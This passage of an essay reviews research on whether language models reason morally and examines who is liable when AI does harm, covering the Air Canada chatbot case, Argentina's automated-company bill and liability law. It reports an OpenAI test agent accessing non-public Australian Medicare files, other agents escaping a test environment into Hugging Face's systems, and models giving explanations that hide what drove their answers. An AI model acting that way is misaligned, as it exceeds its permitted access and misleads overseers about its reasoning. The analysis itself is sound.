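Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. One chart gives the models' divergence from the human pattern as about 0.20 to 0.76, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, but another shows every model above 0.60. The overall table puts 10% of responses at Stage 4, but a breakdown by model shows Stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% of each model's responses, which would make less than 2% overall. We can still believe that the models scored higher than most people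 do, but we can't rely on any exact figure for how much higher.

The evidence that training is responsible has a more serious problem. Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they think had less training in moral talk. They report that it used fewer moral words and scored at a lower stage than comparable general models. It did use fewer moral words, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of almost the same size from the same company. Qwen3-32B had the lowest average of all thirteen models.

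Kasat and colleagues also argue that a system giving the same kind of reasoning about every dilemma is not really reasoning about any of them. This does not follow, because someone who cared about people's rights in every case would also be scored at the same stage each time. Kohlberg himself expected people to reason at much the same stage about different problems. The models' decisions did vary, since they nearly always chose to break the rule in the trolley and stolen-food cases and to follow it in the doctor's case.

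The doctor's case also casts doubt on the evidence for decoupling, because in Kohlberg's scheme a person can defend either following or breaking a rule at almost any stage. A patient's right to the truth, for example, is a good Stage 5 reason for a doctor to follow the rule against lying. But in one of the paper's charts, breaking a rule counts as the principled choice, so a model that reasons at Stage 6 and then follows the rule looks inconsistent.

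A model could be competent at moral reasoning without having developed as humans do. Chess programs became very strong without first making the mistakes children make. Testing thirteen finished models of different sizes is also not like testing one child at thirteen ages. To look for development, researchers would have to test the same model repeatedly during its training. Kasat and colleagues say that their explanation is a hypothesis, and that proving it would take evidence from inside the models. They have shown that a machine can talk like a Stage 6 reasoner, so Kohlberg's stages are nearly useless for finding out whether a machine actually reasons that way.

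### Good answers for good reasons

The stages fail to separate *moral performance* from *moral competence*. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model may perform well without being competent, just as a student who has memorised last year's answers may do very well in an exam that repeats the questions.

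Haas and her co-authors call the risk of mistaking imitation for competence the *facsimile problem*. Heinz's dilemma has been in textbooks for decades, so a model may answer it well because it has learned many good answers to it. Psychologists met a similar difficulty with psychopaths, who could pass a test of moral knowledge just by knowing what other people condemn. Haas and her co-authors recommend some tests designed to expose imitation and others to find positive evidence of competence. To expose imitation, a researcher might change the story so that the druggist has already offered Heinz the drug for free. A model that still argued that life matters more than property would be repeating a familiar answer, even though Heinz no longer has to steal the drug.

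The distinction matters in practice because imitation may fail in unfamiliar cases. UAB, one co-author's university, gives the example of relying on a model to decide who receives an organ transplant.

Most existing tests are poorly suited to finding this kind of competence. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that they may not adequately assess the reasoning that real decisions require. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) makes a related complaint about tests of what a model values. A model that cares about harm might add up the harm to everyone, or it might refuse ever to use one person merely as a means. A test showing that a model rates harm as important doesn't show whether it can apply either principle to a case.

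In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models could identify, weigh and combine the morally relevant features of a case. The models did at least as well as people under favourable conditions, but they often missed the important features when these were mixed with irrelevant detail. This weakness matters because the important facts in real cases are not usually marked in advance.

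### A spill, a sale and a question about privacy

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tried to test competence without deciding which answers are right. They asked whether an AI agent's decisions are coherent, and proposed four conditions:

- *Verdict stability*: rewording a situation should not change the decision.
- *Monotonicity*: as one feature gets steadily worse, the decision may change, but it should not swing back again.
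- *Decisiveness*: the same situation should not produce opposite decisions on different runs.
- *Pareto viability*: the agent should not choose something that everyone involved considers worse, when it has permission to choose the better option.

The researchers tested nine models in three imaginary jobs. One agent monitors a chemical plant and finds a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review. Another could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost. The third works for a financial service, where a new customer wants a direct answer about data policies but the agent's instructions favour sending a link. The researchers wrote each story in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran every combination 100 times. They also made versions with extra facts that settled the matter.

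No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. For eight of the nine, changing only the wording shifted how often the model chose an action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one job. The largest shift was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Doing well in one job did not predict doing well in another. For example, on a combined score from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the question about data.

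The models did much better on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost a little more, and 2% of the time when it would have taken half the customer's pension. This looks like the regular pattern of recognising reasons that Fischer and Ravizza required for responsibility. GPT-5.4 fell short of that pattern on the same task, because it recommended the plan less often as the price rose but more often again at the highest price.

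Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that anyone can *align*, meaning make reliably follow human norms, values or intentions. Three scenarios are too few to support that conclusion. They were also deliberately hard cases with two defensible choices, and no people took the test for comparison. A thoughtful person might well decide such a case differently on different days, but a swing of 99 points is not ordinary indecision. It means that the model nearly always acts when given one wording and almost never acts when given another, so something other than a moral reason determines its choice there.

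The model's answers to the versions with an agreed best answer are also troubling. In the data case, Claude Sonnet sometimes insisted on giving details even after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had said she would rather read the policy online. Openness is usually good, but here the model applied it as a rule when the reasons for it no longer held.

A high score would not show that an agent was moral. Several models scored almost full marks because they consistently did what the plant's engineer asked, regardless of the size of the leak. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum and warn that training models to score well on them might encourage rigid rule-following.

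### Which is worse?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for another kind of coherence, called *transitivity*. Judgements about which wrongs are worse are transitive if they all fit a single ranking. Someone breaks this rule if they think that injuring a stranger is worse than betraying a friend, that betraying a friend is worse than damaging a temple, and that damaging the temple is worse than injuring the stranger. Each judgement may sound reasonable, but no ranking fits all three. Wasson and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who weighs one wrong against another must make transitive judgements.

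The researchers took seven kinds of wrong from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces people's moral judgements to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Five models chose the worse wrong in every possible pair, at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices. The researchers recorded the probability a model gave to each option just before answering, rather than relying on the answer it printed.

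Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when the researchers required only that the model lean towards the choice the ranking predicted in each pair. Only eight did when they required at least 90% certainty on every choice. Only 13 sets fitted the description of a model that has several rankings and draws on different ones at different times. When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a neat, human-looking ranking with physical harm at the top. This order was partly a product of the averaging, because in three of those four models it matched none of the separate sets.

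Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. If a model chose at random in each of the 21 choices, only about one set in 400 would fit a ranking. But a model that favoured whichever option came first could also produce a consistent ranking, depending on how the pairs were arranged. The effect of swapping the two options is therefore more informative. Swapping them changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since exchanging two neighbours in the ranking would count.

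The test made the models answer without reasoning first, so the results are good evidence that these models' quick answers are unstable, but little evidence about a model that can deliberate before choosing. The test also left out Anthropic's Claude models because they do not provide the necessary probabilities. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the options.

### The philosophers' checklists

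Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present *MoReBench*, a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas, as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance. It tests the analysis a model writes rather than the verdict it reaches. For each dilemma, philosophers wrote a checklist of points a good answer should make, and leading models covered only about 60 to 75% of those points.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result is unfair to the models. (Lazar had also worked on the more sceptical studies by Kilov and Snoswell.) The philosophers had to list everything that mattered, while the models had to write an essay, and even a good essay leaves things out. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. The checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 included between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while the same models'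 essays had covered only about 70%.

Many of the philosophers' criteria were also stricter than MoReBench's instructions allowed. Some combined several points, and others tied the answer to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke the instructions, and had another model check the changes. The average score of thirteen models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

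This is good evidence that models can name the considerations in a moral problem. It is weaker evidence of how well they reason, because very weak models did almost as well as strong ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewriting, the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that moral knowledge is widespread among models. It could equally mean that a long list of sensible-sounding points will match most checklists, especially when a language model judges the matches.

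Points found only in the models' checklists also outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by more than two to one. But most of the models' extra points concerned how to conduct the analysis, such as presenting the dilemma fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more points of their own than the models did.

Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can write good checklists and still fail in a messier setting where it has to notice on its own what matters, so their findings are compatible with those of Libert and Wasson. A member of a hospital committee might be able to list every point for and against a treatment, yet vote differently depending on how the secretary worded the agenda. She would understand a good deal about medical ethics, but nobody should let her decide alone. Current models seem to be in roughly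 her position, though we would know more if people had taken the same tests.

### Switching neurons off

All of this evidence comes from what models write or choose. Researchers have also begun to look for morality in a model's internal activity, the calculations between reading a question and producing a word. Kasat and colleagues cite Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), who found clusters of artificial neurons that specialise in particular moral foundations. They used *ablation*, which means switching off parts of a network to see what changes. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues identified patterns of activity linked to concepts such as honesty and morality. They could make a model behave more or less immorally in text-based games by strengthening or weakening such patterns.

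These results count against the simplest version of ventriloquism, in which a model only adds moral language to a decision it has already made. If changing the activity linked to a moral concept changes what a model does, the concept helps produce the behaviour. It may still not play the role that competence requires. A model needs some representation of disloyalty to write a convincing traitor, and it could use the same neurons to predict what other people will say about loyalty. Ablation has the same limit as brain lesion studies, which can show that an ability depends on a region but not what the patient understood.

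Libert and colleagues leave open two explanations for their results, and evidence from inside models might help to separate them. A model may have a fairly stable view of each case that the wording sometimes disturbs, or it may have no such view, so that its decision always depends partly on the wording. Researchers could give a model the same case in several wordings and check whether the activity linked to harm stays the same while the decision flips. They could then make the harm worse and check whether the activity and the decision change as they should. If the activity changed with the harm but not with the wording, the unstable verdicts would look more like a failure of control than of understanding.

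### What the tests leave out

These experiments are mainly evidence about whether models understand norms. Models can recognise high-stage reasons and list most of the considerations philosophers think relevant, which is more than Piaget or Kohlberg found in a typical ten-year-old. The English courts once asked only whether a child knew that an act was seriously wrong, and a current model would easily give the right answer. The courts could assume that a child who called an act seriously wrong understood roughly what an adult would mean by it, but whether a model understands this is disputed.

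Libert's agents had to choose an action, so the tests also provide some evidence about whether they can control their conduct. Control requires that reasons affect what an agent does, but in these tests the wording sometimes affected the choice more than reasons did. Children also often cheat despite knowing better, but they usually want something, such as a better mark. It is hard to say what a model gains by acting under one wording and waiting under another.

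The ability to answer with reasons is harder to judge. Models explain themselves fluently, but Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that these explanations can leave out what produced the answer. When every example in a prompt had "A" as the correct option, models tended to choose A and then give some other justification. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, also often leave out what influenced them. A model's explanation is therefore not enough to establish why it acted. But people also invent reasons after the fact, so these findings don't show that a model can never answer for what it did.

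None of these tests examined whether a model has anything to lose from a sanction. They weren't designed to measure identity over time either, but one of Libert's extra experiments raises a difficulty about it. The experiment varied temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of each word. In a simulated insider-trading case, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, so whoever chose the higher setting made the same model ten times as likely to commit the offence.

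## Air Canada's chatbot: who answers when software does harm

When software does harm, the obvious people to blame are those who built or deployed it. Air Canada once suggested that its chatbot should be held responsible for its own actions.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto because his grandmother had died. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and he asked the chatbot how to get one. It replied that he could apply within 90 days, even if he had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which gave no discount after a trip. Hong and Foster report in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* that Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund less than a week later. Air Canada refused. Business Law Today reports that the airline later admitted the chatbot had used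 "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

Moffatt took his claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes in British Columbia. He had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had carelessly given him false information, and that he had reasonably relied on it and lost money. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Moffatt had shown all this. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

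The airline also argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, quotes Rivers's reply. He took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity "responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to about $812 with interest and fees, as Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info* reports.

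Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had accepted that the chatbot was a person. An airline has to pay when a call-centre worker carelessly misleads a customer in the course of her job, even though she is a separate person. Treating the chatbot as a person would have helped Air Canada only if the chatbot's responsibility replaced the airline's, and Moffatt would then have had a claim against something with no money.

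The decision left open whether a company is at fault when its chatbot gives a wrong answer despite reasonable care. McCarthy Tétrault complains that Rivers said little about why the airline had been negligent, partly because Air Canada gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline might have tried to show that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly, and that reasonable care would not have prevented the mistake. If a company could prove that, it would be less obvious that it had done anything wrong.

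### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another government body. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the non-public material consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names.

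It took three months for the news to reach the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody. The agent reached the files early in the morning. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which was reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
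| 10 September | Nobody new. OpenAI emailed an address where the public can report security problems, and the message went unread. |
| 11 September | Security staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, shortly before Services Australia took the site offline |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister for government services |
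| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public |

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon began by apologising. He said OpenAI had waited to tell the government because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it should have done so much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

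Kwon apologised mostly for the delay, which raises no special problem about machines, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks and chose when and how to report it. Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to assign. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "our models took actions we did not intend." If a human researcher had done the same thing, the police would have had a suspect. But Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about this access until August. A company can also commit the offence, but normally only through the act of an employee, agent or officer, and it is doubtful that "agent" in this legal sense covers software.

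The government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, avoided a direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

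The government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. It plans a dedicated AI regulator, which could penalise companies that fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would be guilty if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Like Britain's law on corporate manslaughter, this would let prosecutors convict a company without first finding a guilty individual. They would not need to prove anything about the model's state of mind either.

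### A wrong with no wrongdoer

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave this kind of problem its usual name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His premise was that people are responsible for what happens only if they know enough about what they are doing and have control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it will behave, and an operator who follows the manual can expect it to behave that way, so one of them is usually responsible when something goes wrong. But a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its maker or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour", as Matthias put it in a phrase quoted in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026). Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour. Since the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is responsible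 for the harm it does.

Mukherjee and Chang show how the gap can widen when one AI system directs others. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several more agents, which copy a huge amount of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user can say he asked for something lawful and had no practical way to supervise what followed. The developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

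Robert Sparrow had illustrated the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007) with an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less they control it. The officer who sent it out did not choose the target. Sparrow thought it made no sense to punish the weapon, because punishment requires something that can suffer. He compared such weapons with child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but are too immature to bear full responsibility. Since he thought a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths, he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

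John Danaher identified a related problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). His argument has four main steps:

1. When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment, either the agent or whoever is responsible for it.
2. As robots do more, they will cause more of these harms.
3. The robots will not deserve punishment, and often neither will their makers or users.
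4. People will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

Danaher called this a *retribution gap*. It is harder to close than a gap in compensation, because no legislature can make someone deserve to suffer. He worried that people would pick scapegoats or lose faith in the law. He also saw that those who think retribution is a bad reason to punish might welcome the gap as a chance to move away from retribution.

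### Tigers, slaves and careless owners

The simplest reply is *strict liability*, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls a neighbour, its keeper generally has to pay, however good the fence was, because he chose to keep a dangerous animal and can buy insurance. Companies that profit from AI agents are in much the same position. Strict liability would have been enough for Moffatt, who wanted his money back, but it would have done little about the Medicare breach, which caused hardly any financial loss. The Australian committee wanted an explanation, an apology and some reason to believe that the breach would not happen again.

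*Vicarious liability*, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, doesn't fit software neatly, because it usually requires that the employee has done something wrong in law, and software has no legal duties to break. But the law has adapted to this sort of problem before. Mukherjee and Chang describe how Roman law dealt with slaves, who often ran businesses although they were not legal persons. If a slave made a deal on his master's orders, the master was liable for all of it. If the slave was managing a fund that his master had set aside for him, called a *peculium*, creditors could claim only up to its value. The Romans could therefore hold someone liable for a slave's dealings without giving the slave any rights. (As a way of treating human beings, it was of course indefensible.)

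Neither kind of liability implies that anyone deserves blame. A third reply is that people can deserve blame for deploying something they know they can't control. Matthias's argument shows at most that nobody foresaw the particular thing a machine did, but people can be careless without foreseeing exactly what will happen. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is careless even if he doesn't know which child it will bite.

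OpenAI's blame for the breach therefore depends largely on what it had reason to expect in June, when it released an agent onto the public internet with fewer safeguards than usual. In July, other OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A similar breach after that would be much harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew by then what its agents might do.

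This reply covers most real cases, but not all. Suppose a hospital carefully tests a diagnostic system and finds that it makes half as many fatal mistakes as its doctors. The system then kills a patient through a mistake that no doctor would have made. The hospital should probably compensate the family, but it would be strange to blame it for choosing the safer option. The death looks more like an accident, such as one caused by a rare fault in a well-made car, than a responsibility gap. That term fits Sparrow's bomber better, because killing people who are surrendering would be a crime if a pilot did it. Even then, an army that knew its weapon sometimes bombed surrendering people, and used it anyway, would deserve a great deal of blame.

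Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a court treat the goal a system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safety measures it had as evidence of how much fault lies with the developer, the company that deployed it and the user. This seems sensible for safety measures, because somebody chose them, but riskier for goals. An agent may pick up a goal that nobody gave it, and treating that goal as a sign of its developer's intention would bring back the unfairness that worried Matthias.

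California passed a law in 2025 that bars one version of the excuse. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's suggestion about its chatbot would presumably have failed under this rule too. But the law does not make anyone liable automatically. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that somebody else was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen it. Matthias's argument was about foresight, so a developer can still use most of it as long as the developer does not claim that the machine acted on its own.

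### Twenty dollars and a robot called Robovie

Danaher's first step is a claim about psychology, and researchers have tested whether people blame machines. For *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?*, Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 40 undergraduates each spend about fifteen minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. The students played a game in which they could win $20 by spotting enough objects in a room. Every student found enough, but Robovie miscounted and refused to award the prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie at least partly accountable. They held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine.

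The students believed they had lost something real, which makes the study more convincing than a questionnaire about an imaginary accident. But a hidden researcher was controlling Robovie, so it conversed much better than a robot of the time could have on its own. Some of the students may have been responding to a human intelligence without knowing it. The study also shows only that people blame machines, not that they are right to. On Strawson's account, blame is inappropriate, however natural it feels, when its target is incapable of ordinary moral relationships.

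*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 3,559 participants. People wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, though they did not think these agents had mental states. They doubted that the punishment would deter anything or give the agents what they deserved. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

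These answers seem to show the retribution gap, but the wording of the questions may partly explain them. People asked how much to punish a robot may choose a high number just to say that what happened was bad. "Punishing" a machine could also mean switching it off or repairing it, which makes sense even if the machine deserves no blame. Better evidence for Danaher comes from *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), in which Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave Sparrow's story about the bomber to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine responsible, and they blamed the humans less when a machine was involved. If jurors think the same way, companies could benefit from presenting their products as independent agents.

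People are also more likely to cheat when a machine can do it for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. In another version, they could delegate the reporting by setting a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to lie. Only about 12% to 16% stayed honest in that version.

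The researchers' result is a good reason to blame people for the goals they set. A manager who tells an agent to recover as much debt as possible, and doesn't ask how, may have avoided giving a dishonest order because he expected the agent to act dishonestly without one. But the researchers did not measure whom people blame, and cheating for small sums in an online study is very different from running an airline.

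### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament considered making the machine itself liable. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to eventually make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Victims could then have claimed against money set aside for the robot, much as people could claim against a Roman slave's *peculium*.

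More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against legal personhood for robots. They thought its supporters overestimated what robots could do and relied too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood would fit, because robots with the status of natural persons would acquire human rights, and robots with the status of companies would still need human beings to represent and direct them. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to avoid responsibility.

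The fear about manufacturers is the strongest of these objections. If the law requires enough money behind each robot to pay for any likely damage, compulsory insurance can provide that money without creating a new legal person. If the law requires less, victims bear the rest of the loss unless they can also sue the manufacturer. The objection about human representatives is weaker, because the law could provide representatives for a robot, as it has for the Whanganui River.

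Parliament reversed its position in October 2020. It said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and that giving them legal personality was not necessary to deal with the harm they cause. It accepted that tracing such harm to a particular human decision might be impossible, but thought the law could avoid the problem by holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. It proposed strict liability, backed by compulsory insurance, for operators of high-risk systems.

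The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive was more cautious. It would have kept the need to prove fault but made claims easier to win. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

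That left the product liability directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, which is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. But unless national law removes the defence, the manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

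The directive would not have helped with either the chatbot or the Medicare files. Only human beings can claim under it, which excludes the Australian government, and it covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, which excludes Moffatt's purely financial loss. A European passenger in his position would have to rely on ordinary national law, and might well have to prove, as he did, that the airline had been careless. The withdrawn proposal was meant to make such claims easier.

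## Argentina's automated company and the American statutes against AI persons

Europe's lawmakers gave up the idea of electronic persons, but in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a bill to create what he called "non-human corporations". He wrote in the *Financial Times* that these companies would have no human employees, and that their AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". CNA, a Singapore news outlet, reported that several legal experts thought Argentina would be the first country with a legal category for companies run by AI.

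The bill is a general reform of company law, which the government drafted in May. The draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines an *automated company* in two short paragraphs. It is a company of any ordinary type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its day-to-day work. It must state in its articles of association that it is automated and put the word "Automatizada" in its name. If its systems harm anyone, the company pays out of its own assets.

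iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains that the legal person under the bill would be the company, which would have the rights, debts and property. The software would own nothing. Some reports have said instead that the bill makes AI a legal person.

### Is anyone in charge?

Reports conflict on the role of humans in these companies. CNA reported in July that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee it, and that administrators who let AI make decisions would still have to supervise the results. Lawrence Cunningham, who studies corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told CNA it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely". But according to iProfesional, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original text as allowing a board of AI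 agents.

An automated company with a human administrator would resemble Garfield.Law, where named solicitors are accountable for the software. If the company had a board of AI agents instead, it might have nobody inside who understood that its conduct could hurt people. Even the badly run ferry company employed plenty of people who understood this.

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that giving AI too much power could reduce corporate accountability. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, defended it before the Senate in June. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe. He may be right, but this doesn't answer Harari's objection, because a company could have fewer accidents than its rivals and still leave nobody accountable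 for them.

Milei has not retreated, and Pessarini reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»* that in New York in September he promised AI companies "limited liability", under which owners can lose what they put into a company but not their personal property, such as their houses. The draft gives this protection to the owners of nearly every type of company, even when the company owes wages or taxes. A judge can make the owners pay if the company is used to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, but only as an exception and only in the case at hand.

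Pablo Serdán, a lawyer whom Pessarini interviewed, asked how anyone could show that a company acted maliciously when its decisions come from algorithms with no will of their own. This is a problem for a criminal prosecution but matters less in a civil claim, because the draft lets a judge look past a company to the people behind it without proof that anybody meant to defraud or harm.

The bill's lack of safeguards is more worrying. The bill grew out of an academic paper by Emiliano Kargieman, founder of the satellite company Satellogic. He had proposed supervisory bodies, insurance, a human committee that would share the company's liability, and an off switch. Maximiliano Firtman, an AI specialist, complained to Pessarini that the bill specifies none of these.

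The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as software. *Algocracia y DAO* explains that an organisation's assets would cover harm done by its software, and that its administrator would pay for the results of his deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of power or breach of the law. An administrator who merely failed to notice a fault might therefore pay nothing.

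### Still in committee

Senators returned to the bill in August after a break of several weeks. El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral* noted that they would have to decide who is responsible when an automated decision causes harm or breaks an obligation. Officials from two provinces, quoted in El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, raised an objection unrelated to machines, that the reform would interfere with provincial powers.

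The government then made a partial concession when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that they would try to amend the bill so that every automated company had identifiable humans responsible for it. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) described this part of the bill as the main target of the changes. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also provides for automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title.

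The Senate's committees were still discussing the government's bill in late September. According to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio*, the national company inspectorate has meanwhile introduced parts of the reform by resolution, such as allowing firms to register an electronic address and accept crypto-assets as capital. The changes Ámbito describes do not include automated companies.

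### Rivers, weather and a talking donkey

American legislatures had begun to move in the other direction four years earlier. In 2022 Idaho passed HB 720, which denies legal personhood to environmental entities, inanimate objects, animals and AI systems. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) says AI was almost an afterthought. The law came before ChatGPT, and public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights.

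North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee by September 2026. All four *exclusion statutes* bar AI systems from legal personhood, and so from holding rights of their own. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven excluded categories, which includes AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather.

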